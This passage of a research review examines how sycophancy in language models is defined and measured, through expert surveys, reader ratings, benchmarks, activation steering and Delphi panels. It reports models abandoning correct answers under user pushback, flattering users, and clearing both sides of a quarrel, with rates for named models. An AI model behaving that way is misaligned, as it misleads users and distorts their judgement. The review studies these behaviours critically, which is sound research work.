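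Neither method shows whether individual experts would give the same answers next month, because that requires them to rate the same cases twice. Shrout and Fleiss point out that when each judge rates each target only once, an analyst cannot separate the judge's particular view of a target from random error. The sycophancy survey asked about each behaviour once, so its low single-rater reliability could reflect firm but conflicting opinions, careless answers or both. Repeating the survey with the same experts after a few weeks would help to tell these apart. Two experts' ratings of a behaviour typically differed by 2.2 points. The disagreement would be mostly noise if one expert's two ratings differed by about as much, and mostly stable if they hardly differed.

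Psychologists who study first impressions have separated shared taste from private taste, meaning a person's own stable preferences, by having people rate the same photographs twice. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018), 60 students each rated 200 photographs twice on a single trait, such as attractiveness or trustworthiness. Shared and private taste explained similar amounts of the variation in ratings of attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance. The paper also cites earlier work by Hönekopp, who found that the two could contribute equally even when Cronbach's alpha, which here measures the reliability of the average rating, was 0.95.

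Experts can differ consistently in their ratings without holding different concepts. An expert who misreads the scale once will probably misread it again, so it also helps to ask experts why they answered as they did. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health, and then interviewed them. Single-rater reliability on the eight rating factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and on one factor they agreed less than they would have by chance. In the interviews, the researchers found three coherent approaches. One put safety first, another put keeping the user engaged first, and a third paid particular attention to culture.

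By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of 106 psychiatrists who agreed this poorly would still give a reliability of 0.91 to 0.98. Jafari and colleagues call such averages arithmetic compromises, since a reply halfway between two clinical approaches may not make sense under either. Their interviews are good evidence that the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. However, the study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't show whether the approaches are widely shared or are the habits of three individuals. The psychiatrists may also have made their ratings sound more principled than they were when explaining them afterwards. A larger panel could show how many psychiatrists hold each view, though it would not remove the disagreement.

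Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three annotators who labelled emotions in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Agreement on individual emotions was very low, with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic, between 0.09 and 0.28. This was partly because one annotator named an emotion for only 184 passages, while the other two did so for 1,593 and 1,369. Counting the blanks as answers would make that annotator's low participation look like a different view of emotion.

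In a larger dataset with 82 raters, Öhman and colleagues separated raters who use many labels overall from raters who draw the boundary between two particular emotions differently. The same distinction matters for sycophancy, because single-rater reliability falls both when experts apply the same concept more or less strictly and when they hold different concepts.

### The cultural consensus model

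Anthropologists often have to work out a community's shared beliefs from informants who disagree, without knowing which answers are correct in that culture. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a statistical model for this. They assume that one set of correct answers applies to everybody, that informants answer independently, and that each informant is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another.

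Each informant i has a competence Dᵢ, the probability of knowing an answer. An informant who doesn't know it guesses among the L options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

For yes-or-no questions, two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 should match on 0.48 + 0.52 / 2 = 74% of them. The researcher works backwards from the observed 74%, correcting it for guessing to get 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, the product of the two competences. With three or more informants, there are enough of these products to estimate each person's competence, and the researcher can then give more weight to the answers of those who know more.

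Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. They estimated each student's competence without using the answer key, and the estimates correlated 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method also recovered the correct answers to 39 of the 40 questions. It got the other one wrong because most of the students mistakenly thought the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

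The method works only if there is a single set of answers to recover. To check this, the researcher arranges the corrected matches between all pairs of informants in a table and runs a factor analysis on it. This analysis is used to find structure among the respondents, unlike the earlier factor analyses of the sycophancy survey, which were used to find groups of behaviours. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern in the table that factor accounts for. If a single set of answers underlies everyone's responses, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every informant should be positively related to the first factor. In the general knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

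Informants in Guatemala who classified 27 diseases shared a clear idea of which were contagious, but not of which needed hot or cold remedies. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. All 24 informants agreed that measles was contagious and arthritis was not. For hot and cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants were negatively related to the first factor. Romney and colleagues considered whether the other 12 might form a culture of their own, but the answers of those 12 had no dominant factor either.

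Researchers often require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second. This is only a rule of thumb, and *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports that a version of the consensus model performed well on several datasets with ratios between 2.6 and 2.8. Passing the test can also be misleading. In the example of the two camps, experts within a camp match on every behaviour, and experts from different camps match on eight of 12. The corrected matches are 1 and 0.33, the first two eigenvalues are about 69 and 31, and the ratio is 2.2, so the data fail the test, as they should. But an analyst who uses correlations between experts instead of corrected matches gets a ratio of 3.2, which passes. Adding four behaviours that everyone agrees on also raises the ratio for corrected matches to 3.2, although the dispute about omissions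 hasn't changed.

If the experts answered the disputed questions independently, the ratio for corrected matches would be around seven or eight, so the ratio helps distinguish camps from scattered disagreement. A ratio just above three is weak evidence of a single concept, especially in a survey with many easy cases. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a test that does not rely on the ratio.

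Ye and colleagues report no consensus analysis, but their data would allow one. The 1986 model by Romney and colleagues handles only categorical answers, so an analyst would have to reduce the ratings to yes or no, or use a version for ordered scales like the one in *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026). The result is hard to predict. Romney and colleagues found average correlations between informants of 0.69 for contagion, 0.30 for general knowledge and 0.13 for hot and cold remedies, and they doubt that the model applies much below 0.3. The sycophancy survey's roughly comparable figure, recalculated as 0.33, is close to that threshold.

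Even if the survey answers clearly passed the model's test for consensus, that would not justify weighting them by each expert's "competence", which in the model means agreement with the consensus. A student who often disagrees with the others on a quiz is usually wrong, but an expert who disagrees about a definition may belong to a minority with good reasons. Weighting by competence would further reduce that minority's influence. A survey team could use the model to test whether there is a consensus without using it to weight the answers.

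### Disagreement as information

Researchers who build datasets for language models used to treat disagreement between annotators as error and settle it by majority vote. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material, and that a single "true" label discards this information. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for these differences. As Öhman and colleagues summarise the argument, nobody should assume that they are mistakes.

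Later work partly supports them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two human preference datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that annotators also differ in how often they use each label, so not all of the variation comes from ambiguous cases. However, *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret unstated links between sentences, attributes some variation to annotators who misread the text. Similarly, if experts misread the sycophancy survey's scale, keeping their answers as a perspective on sycophancy would only preserve the misunderstanding.

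A survey that aims to define a label should therefore publish the full distribution of answers for each case, along with each expert's anonymised answers across all cases. Readers could then see that an average of 0.6 comes from 60 experts who accept all the omissions and 40 who accept none. Vote shares alone wouldn't reveal this split, because they are the same whether or not the experts form camps.

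A benchmark still has to score each reply, and its builders can't always report a distribution. They could score models on the four behaviours that everyone calls sycophantic and the four that nobody does, and report omissions separately. Readers from either camp could then add the omissions to the sycophancy score or leave them out.

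## Reader ratings, benchmarks and model internals compared with expert judgements

Researchers can also check the experts' boundary with methods that don't rely on expert opinion. If readers' ratings of chatbot conversations, automatic benchmarks and measurements inside a model all support the same boundary, it is less likely to reflect only the habits of the 106 researchers. Psychologists call this agreement convergent evidence. They also look for discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure separates a construct from similar ones. For example, a sycophancy score that rises just as much when a model is merely polite doesn't measure sycophancy specifically. Cronbach and Meehl's hypothetical anxiety test had both kinds of support.

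Discriminant evidence is hard to get for sycophancy, which Batzner and colleagues find difficult to distinguish from related concepts in alignment research. For example, they mention a team that used the term "sycophancy" in the August 2024 version of a preprint and "agreeableness bias" in the October version.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if the methods aren't independent. The sycophancy survey's team included people who had worked on the ELEPHANT benchmark, on experiments with model internals and on a study of effects on users. One of them also supplied most of the conversations for the largest set of reader ratings. Any agreement between these studies could partly come from shared ideas about what sycophancy is.

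### Ratings by 877 readers

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) tried to measure sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer, such as those about relationships or moral dilemmas. They drew on dictionaries and earlier papers to write 30 statements about how a chatbot behaves. Across three studies, 877 people recruited online each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

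The first study used conversations about stress. In the other two, the chatbot was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. Rehani and colleagues used the first two studies to cut the list to eight statements in three groups, and the third to test whether that grouping held for new readers and conversations. The table shows results from the third study.

| Factor | What the statements say about the chatbot | Average, flattering chatbot | Average, challenging chatbot | Correlation with perceived empathy |
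|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's view, didn't disagree, didn't question assumptions | 4.20 | 3.01 | .34 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, sought the user's good graces | 3.64 | 2.37 | −.06 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic, seemed excited to engage | 4.01 | 3.61 | .45 |

The three-factor model had a CFI of .94 and an RMSEA of .11. These improved to .97 and .08 when the analysts allowed for the similar wording of two statements about disagreement. The original model meets neither of the thresholds that Ye and colleagues used (.95 and .06), and the adjusted one meets only the CFI threshold. A single-factor model fitted significantly worse. The three-factor model still fits much better than any valid model of the experts' ratings, none of which had a CFI above .643.

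The experts all rated the same 24 descriptions, so the correlations in their data came from differences between experts. The readers saw different conversations, so many of the correlations in their data came from differences between chatbots. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary readers have a more coherent idea of sycophancy than specialists.

The effect of the chatbots' instructions can be estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. In the second study, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness had a correlation of .61. If about half the readers saw each kind of chatbot, the instructions alone would produce a correlation of about .50, because they raised both scores together. Among readers who saw the same kind of chatbot, the correlation was only about .22. In the third study, the correlation was .49 overall and about .27 among readers who saw the same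 kind of chatbot. Rehani and colleagues report evidence of a general sycophancy factor behind the three groups, but much of that factor must come from instructions that made the same chatbot both agree and flatter. They suggest testing chatbots that are high on one factor and low on the others, which would show how strongly the factors are correlated when the instructions don't raise them together.

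Overall sycophancy scores correlated with perceived empathy at .32 in the second study and .24 in the third. Rehani and colleagues think the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic, which fits the earlier finding that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic. But the scale may also be measuring some warmth directly. Excitement correlated more strongly with empathy (.45 in both studies) than with the scale's other two factors (.26 to .37), so the evidence that it is distinct from empathy is weak. Obsequiousness was almost uncorrelated with empathy.

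Adding the three factors together also hides opposite results. Readers trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, so the total score was almost unrelated to trust.

The scale has a more basic limitation as a guide to the boundary, because none of its statements about agreement covers whether the user was right. A chatbot that supports a sensible view therefore scores as high on uncritical agreement as one that supports a foolish view.

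### Experts and readers on excitement

The experts rated excitement in engaging with the user as close to neutral, while the reader study made it one of the three parts of sycophancy. These results need not conflict, because the two groups answered different questions. Ye and colleagues asked the experts whether excitement counts as sycophantic. The readers only rated whether a chatbot seemed excited, and none of the eight statements they rated includes the word "sycophantic". Rehani and colleagues had themselves put excitement on their initial list of possible components.

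Excitement could accompany sycophancy without being part of it, just as salespeople who flatter their customers probably also smile a lot, though smiling isn't flattery. In that case, both results would be correct.

The readers' ratings fit this explanation quite well. In both studies, the flattering chatbots scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the challenging ones on uncritical agreement, but only about 0.4 points higher on excitement. Even the challenging chatbots seemed fairly excited. The fact that excitement formed a separate factor means little, since two statements with nearly the same meaning will do so in almost any questionnaire. Rehani and colleagues say that excitement seems, at least in theory, the least necessary of the three.

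Factor analysis can also remove something that belongs to a concept. Two of the five dictionaries that Rehani and colleagues consulted define sycophantic praise as insincere. The team dropped its statements about sincerity and naturalness because they caused statistical problems and were inconsistently related to the rest. Dropping them was a sensible way to build a reliable questionnaire, but it doesn't show that insincerity is irrelevant to sycophancy. Readers may be unable to tell whether a chatbot is sincere, or may not think the question makes sense.

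The expert survey and the reader study agree more closely on flattery and on siding with the user. The experts rated both behaviours as sycophantic, and readers' ratings of both clearly separated the two kinds of chatbot. However, the readers' statement about flattery includes the word "excessive", so it has the same problem as "unwarranted" in the expert survey.

### Gemini's two rankings

The details make Gemini's first place on SycEval and last place on ELEPHANT a much less convincing example of how fragmented sycophancy research has become, although it is often used as one.

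*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions and then disputed their answers, defending a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when it was wrong. The rebuttals came in four strengths, from a bare statement that the model was mistaken to a rebuttal with a made-up citation and abstract. The study counted any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right as sycophancy.

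| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.22% | 9.25% | 62.47% |
| Claude Sonnet | 39.13% | 18.31% | 57.44% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 42.32% | 14.40% | 56.71% |

Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval only because the total includes corrections, where a model changes a wrong answer to a right one. It had the lowest rate of changes from right to wrong, which the expert panel rated as the most sycophantic behaviour. If SycEval left out corrections, as the panel's boundary does, Gemini would be the least sycophantic model on both benchmarks.

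Gemini didn't necessarily resist pressure better than the other models. It must have started with a wrong answer in at least 53% of the replies counted, so it may have had fewer right answers to abandon. Fanous and colleagues also compared the models on different sets of replies, because they left out those that didn't answer the question. Their analysis covers 816 of 2,000 possible series of rebuttals for Gemini, but 1,686 for ChatGPT.

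ELEPHANT measures something else. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain with others. A language model judges whether each reply validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts the user's framing. For each behaviour, the score compares the tested model with people who answered the same posts:

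S = average of (s_model − s_human)

Cheng and colleagues mark each reply 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the human rate from the model's rate, so a model that validates users as often as people do scores zero. One set of posts comes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and includes only cases where the community said they were. On these posts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.01 for validation and −0.21 for accepting the user's framing, while GPT-4o scored 0.76 and 0.34. They also gave the models both sides of the same quarrel, and Gemini told both parties that they were not at fault in 15% of cases, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

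A model can also score low on sycophancy because it is harsh. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the benchmark, which included posts whose writers the community had cleared. Gemini wrongly cleared only 18% of the writers at fault, the lowest share among eight models, but it wrongly blamed 47% of the innocent ones, the highest share. The test with both sides of a quarrel has the same problem. It counts only the cases in which a model clears both parties, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score.

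SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues says that SycEval tested Flash as well. Only three model families appear in both benchmarks. Two unrelated rankings of three models would be exact opposites one time in six, so the reversal could easily be a coincidence.

The benchmarks may still measure different behaviours, since a model could give way to a user in an argument about algebra but be blunt about how that user treated a friend. But the reversal is weak evidence that sycophancy consists of unrelated behaviours, because the different models and scoring rules could also explain it. Running both benchmarks on the same 20 or 30 models would be a much better test.

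Rankings can change even on a single benchmark. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran ELEPHANT's Reddit-based tests on four newer models, through both the API, which researchers normally use, and the ordinary website. Averaged over four types of social sycophancy, Claude was the least sycophantic through the API (45.4%, against 47.1% for Gemini), but Gemini was the least sycophantic on the website (57.4%, against 63.8% for Claude). DeepSeek cleared both sides of a quarrel in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% on the website. The definition of sycophancy was the same throughout, so a reversal of ranks does not by itself indicate that two tests measure different constructs.

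### Agreement and praise inside a model

A language model computes its reply in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers as an intermediate result. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for patterns in these numbers that go with particular behaviours. They used simple arithmetic and facts that the model got right when asked neutrally. If the model repeated a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, they counted this as sycophantic agreement. Repeating a correct claim counted as genuine agreement, and adding a remark such as "You are brilliant" counted as sycophantic praise.

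For each behaviour, they averaged the numbers over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that didn't:

w = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

If h is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, and w is the direction in which the behaviour shifts h, the researchers can steer the model by replacing h with h + αw as it runs. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

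In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about .99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity fell to about .07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below .2 throughout. Steering one of the three behaviours changed it strongly and left the other two almost unchanged. Results were similar in two smaller models.

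The difference between the two kinds of agreement is useful discriminant evidence because the replies can be identical. It supports the experts' view that abandoning a correct answer is sycophantic and agreeing with a correct user isn't. But the researchers had sorted the replies into these groups beforehand, and the method will find a direction for almost any two groups that a model represents differently. One group consisted of false statements and the other of true ones, so the direction for sycophantic agreement may partly represent falsehood rather than deference to the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that this direction's relation to honesty and deception is still an open question.

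The experiment also can't distinguish acceptable praise from sycophantic praise, because it treated all exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic, deserved or not. Vennemeyer and colleagues made that distinction in their 2026 study of excessive praise, and found sycophantic praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning tasks and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

Agreement and praise can be controlled separately, which is evidence against sycophancy being a single kind of behaviour with one common cause. Both could still belong to the category. A car can fail its roadworthiness test because of its brakes or its headlights, which break for different reasons and need different repairs, yet "unroadworthy" is still a useful category. A shared mechanism also wouldn't make two behaviours equally sycophantic. For example, genuine and sycophantic agreement shouldn't be treated alike just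 because they look almost the same in the early layers.

Behaviours that researchers can steer separately may still change together in ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of replies to make it validate users less. Its validation score on the Reddit posts fell from 0.58 to −0.03, but its indirectness score also fell, from 0.75 to 0.32. Training the model to challenge users' framing didn't lower its framing score, which rose slightly. They also tested a larger Llama model that other researchers had adjusted to be more truthful. It validated users much less than the standard version (0.12 against 0.51) but told both sides of a quarrel that they weren't at fault almost as often (62% against 67%). Whether an intervention on one behaviour also changes another seems to depend on the intervention and the pair of behaviours, so these results don't divide sycophancy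 into clearly separate parts.

### Effects on users

A 2025 experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues separated two behaviours that sycophantic chatbots often combine, validating the user and presenting only facts that support the user's side. According to Ye and colleagues, validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation more and think better of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

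The experts distinguished less sharply, rating both selective information and indiscriminate affirmation of feelings as clearly sycophantic. A regulator therefore can't infer from a high rating what a behaviour does to people. Under a law against impairing users' judgement, like the one proposed in California, a regulator would have more reason to target selective information than affirmation.

However, different effects don't require different labels, and they don't make validation harmless. A user who enjoys the validation may come back more often and hear more one-sided facts, which an experiment that examines each component separately would miss. The reader ratings can't replace such experiments, because the readers were judging other people's conversations. Rehani and colleagues point out that someone who receives flattery may notice it less than an onlooker does.

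### Labels on the same conversations

Having experts, ordinary readers and language models label the same transcripts would be the most direct way to compare the methods. Existing studies make parts of this comparison. Rehani and colleagues had three language models apply their scale to all 838 conversations in the collection that had supplied the readers' examples. All three clearly separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, and the researchers concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do.

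On excitement, the readers' ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed by about 0.4 points, while the language models' ratings differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points. The readers rated only a small sample of the conversations, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The models may have formed one overall impression of each chatbot and applied it to every statement. If so, their ratings would be good for detecting a flattering chatbot but bad for showing which parts of sycophancy occur together.

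Three expert annotators labelled 450 examples for ELEPHANT, and their majority labels agreed fairly well with those of the scoring language model (a kappa of at least .65 for each behaviour). The annotators also agreed well with one another, after discussing their differences in a pilot round. But they judged, for example, whether a reply validated the user, not whether the validation was excessive. Their agreement shows that the model can detect the behaviours, but not whether experts would call them sycophantic.

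A full comparison would need to ask experts, readers and models whether the reply in each transcript validates the user and whether it is sycophantic. Suppose a chatbot tells a user who has quarrelled with a friend that their anger is understandable. If all three groups classify the reply as validating but differ over whether it is sycophantic, their disagreement is about where the boundary of sycophancy lies. If they differ over whether it validates the user at all, their disagreement is about what happened in the conversation, and a clearer definition of sycophancy wouldn't resolve it.

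## Delphi studies as an alternative to a single survey

Ye and colleagues surveyed their 106 researchers once, and no respondent saw anyone else's answers. A respondent who had misread the scale had no reason to notice, and nobody found out why some researchers considered omitted criticism sycophantic and others didn't. A Delphi study is meant to fix both problems by asking the same experts several times. Between rounds the experts see the group's anonymous answers, often with reasons, and may revise their own.

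### How a Delphi study works

The organisers choose a panel of experts and send them statements such as "A model that leaves out a serious criticism is sycophantic even if the user didn't ask for criticism." Each expert rates every statement and can explain the rating in a comment. The organisers then send each expert the spread of ratings, the comments without names and their own rating. An expert who rated the statement 5 out of 5 might learn that most of the panel chose 2 because they think a model needn't volunteer criticism. That expert can then lower the rating, or keep it and answer the objection.

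Anonymity should make it easier for panellists to disagree with senior colleagues and to change their minds without embarrassment. Organisers often reword, merge or drop statements between rounds. They stop when agreement reaches a threshold or when the answers no longer change much. They should set the threshold before the first round, since anyone who has seen the ratings can pick a threshold that gives the result they prefer.

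Delphi studies have no standard threshold for agreement. *Phase 2 of CATALISE* (Bishop, Snowling and colleagues, 2017), a study of terms for children's language problems, notes that other studies have required anything from 51% to 80%. The choice of threshold can decide the outcome. Suppose 20 experts rate the statement about unrequested criticism from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One chooses 2, five choose 3, eleven choose 4 and three choose 5, so the median is 4.

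| Rule for consensus | Result | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 51% choose 4 or 5 | 70% | Yes |
| At least 75% choose 4 or 5 | 70% | No |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, and more than 50% on it | 95% and 55% | Yes |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, and more than 60% on it | 95% and 55% | No |

The last two rules both come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which gives the figure as 60% in its methods section and 50% in its supplement. The length of the scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites a comparison of three scales in which a five-point scale with a 75% cut-off produced the least consensus and a nine-point scale the most.

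### Naming children's language problems

Specialists in children's language had much the same difficulty as sycophancy researchers. They used the terms "specific language impairment", "language delay" and "developmental dysphasia" for children with unexplained language problems, sometimes precisely and sometimes loosely. *Why is it so hard to reach agreement on terminology?* describes a live debate in 2012 that ended without agreement on how to define specific language impairment.

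The CATALISE project dealt with the dispute in two stages, first the criteria and then the terminology. For the first stage, described in *CATALISE*, Bishop, Snowling and colleagues (2016) recruited 59 experts from six English-speaking countries. Thirty-nine were speech and language therapists, and the other 20 included psychologists, teachers, charity representatives and five physicians.

The organisers told the panel that the criteria were meant to identify children who need more specialist help than a classroom usually offers. This removed one source of disagreement, because a child who does badly on a grammar test may still manage well in everyday life. The panel rated 46 statements drawn mainly from a journal's special issue on the dispute. Two moderators, Bishop and Snowling, used the ratings and comments to turn these into 27 statements for a second round, which 57 of the 59 experts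 completed. At least 80% agreed with each of 24 statements, counting those who only slightly favoured it.

The second stage used nearly the same panel, now 57 people, and a target of 75%.

| Round | Statements | Response rate | Range of agreement | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 93% | 30–98% | 74% |
| Second | 21 | 91% | 46–98% | 90% |

The panel recommended "language disorder" for problems that are likely to last into middle childhood or beyond and that significantly affect a child's social life or education. It recommended "developmental language disorder" for cases not associated with a known biomedical condition, such as Down syndrome or a brain injury. Unlike the World Health Organization's older classification, the panel did not require a gap between verbal and nonverbal ability for a diagnosis.

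Median agreement rose from 74% to 90%, but this doesn't show how many experts changed their minds, because the moderators had reworded some of the statements after reading the comments. They had also held a one-day meeting with 22 panel members and 23 other specialists, so the discussion wasn't fully anonymous. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that moderators change statements to make agreement more likely in the next round. That is a good way to find a convention that people will accept, but it would be a poor way to report how specialists already use a term, since the moderators help to produce the usage they report.

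Some disagreements remained. Two statements about names for subtypes of language disorder reached only 68% and 46% agreement. A threshold of 65% would have accepted the first. Some panellists disliked "disorder" because it sounded medical, placed the problem "inside the child" and might lower teachers' expectations. The moderators partly addressed this objection by excluding children who had simply had too little exposure to the language used at school. Others pointed out that "developmental" becomes confusing as people grow up, and one proposal was to drop the word for adults.

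The sharpest criticism came from German-speaking countries. According to *Definition and terminology of developmental language disorders*, physicians there objected to dropping the word "specific" and weren't convinced that the terminology needed changing. The paper notes that CATALISE had under-represented their profession. *Early detection of primary developmental language disorders* raises the concern that the new scheme of risk factors and co-occurring conditions could lead people to skip distinguishing one diagnosis from another.

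Bishop and colleagues tested whether agreement depended on country or profession and found no significant differences. But the test of profession compared therapists with everyone else, and the second panel had only four physicians, so objections from all four to a term would have changed the non-therapists' average only slightly. The restriction to English-speaking countries is easier to defend. The organisers chose it because language problems and the words for them differ between languages, and they hoped others would copy the method. German-speaking specialists later did something similar, with a professional society holding expert meetings of 43 and 33 participants in 2019 and leading its own search for a consensus.

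CATALISE produced a convention and a boundary chosen for a purpose. It did not show that children with developmental language disorder share a cause, or that they need different treatment from children whose language problems accompany another condition. The panel recommended separating these groups partly because their treatment may differ, but Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that this reason rests on clinical judgement, as few studies have compared treatments across conditions. A panel can therefore reach a high level of agreement on a statement that has very little evidence for it.

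### Three questions about each symptom

A study of gaming disorder asked its expert panel for more than agreement. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine criteria for "internet gaming disorder" and requires any five. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification, requires all of a shorter set: impaired control, priority over other activities, continued gaming despite harm, and distress or impairment. In a Korean study of adolescents at high risk, 32.4% met the DSM-5 definition, about five times the 6.4% who met the ICD-11 one.

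Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues (2021), in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, took 29 international experts through three rounds. The experts judged each criterion on three grounds:

- diagnostic validity, the extent to which the criterion is a feature of the condition;
- clinical utility, the extent to which it distinguishes problematic behaviour from normal behaviour;
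- prognostic value, the extent to which it predicts that the problem will persist or return.

A symptom can be common in a disorder without helping to diagnose it. A cough is a feature of pneumonia, for example, but it does little to distinguish pneumonia from a cold. Similarly, the experts judged that playing to escape or to improve one's mood doesn't separate problematic from unproblematic gaming. Plenty of people play after work to forget about their jobs. If the experts had only been asked whether escapism should be a criterion, and most had said no, we wouldn't know whether they thought that people with the disorder don't play to escape or that everybody does.

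The panel gave low ratings on all three grounds to tolerance, which in addiction means needing more for the same effect, and to deception about gaming. It rated the ICD-11 guidelines high on all three, except the one about losing interest in other activities. These matching ratings may be correct, but experts may also have already made up their minds about a criterion and given it the same rating three times. Separate questions are only useful if respondents treat them separately. The CATALISE panel rated each statement for both relevance and validity in the first stage, and the organisers dropped the relevance question because the experts found all but two statements relevant.

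In this study, "diagnostic validity" also refers only to the experts' opinion that a criterion belongs to the condition, and a study of patients could prove that opinion wrong. Some interview studies had already found escapism and deception less accurate than other criteria. Those findings support the panel's view of deception, but the experts had probably read them, so the agreement isn't fully independent. The panel did not end the dispute, and *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) still describes a debate about whether either classification is valid and whether it applies across cultures.

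A sycophancy panel could ask three similar questions about each behaviour: whether sycophantic models typically show it, whether it distinguishes them from models that are merely polite, and whether it predicts other faults, such as giving way on facts. Excitement, for example, might score high on the first question and low on the second. Answers to the third question are predictions, so researchers could check them by testing models.

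### The 2026 panel on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. They recruited by direct invitation, nomination, open sign-up and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The panel rated 24 types of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 members (79%) finished all three. Apart from a question about their top concerns, experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

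To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For example, an expert could give a risk a 70% chance of causing minor harm and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if current practices continued. With pragmatic countermeasures, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks.

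In the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings, the anonymous comments and summaries of the comments. Saeri and colleagues report the resulting ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, so their article doesn't show how much the feedback influenced the experts. The later questionnaires were also pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers. This saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so stable answers would be weak evidence that the experts had reconsidered them.

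The experts also rated how vulnerable and how responsible different groups are, such as developers, regulators and the public. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The authors conclude that experts agree most at the extremes, but the consensus rule may have contributed to this pattern. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, more than half the experts must have chosen 5, the highest rating. This automatically satisfies half of the version of the rule that requires more than 50% of ratings to be at the median. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this.

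This panel rated the seriousness of 24 risk categories from an existing catalogue, which is a different task from deciding what counts as sycophancy. The category descriptions mentioned reward hacking under misalignment and deception under dangerous capabilities, but nobody asked the experts which behaviours those terms cover. Two experts could agree that deception by AI is a grave risk and still disagree about which borderline cases count as deception.

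Unclear categories caused problems for the ranking. For the risk labelled "AI welfare and rights", some experts rated harm to AI systems and others rated harm to humans, so the main figures exclude it. Other categories overlapped. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". More rounds of rating wouldn't settle where it belongs unless the organisers asked the panel that question.

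Evidence can also settle the two kinds of question to different degrees. By 2030 it will be clear whether some of the feared catastrophes have happened, though a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was the right probability. No later event will show whether omitting a criticism was sycophantic. Saeri and colleagues draw a similar distinction within their own results, regarding disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual and disagreement about who is responsible as largely a matter of values. Disagreement about the line between tact and sycophancy has much in common with disagreement about responsibility.

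### Reasons, conformity and dropout

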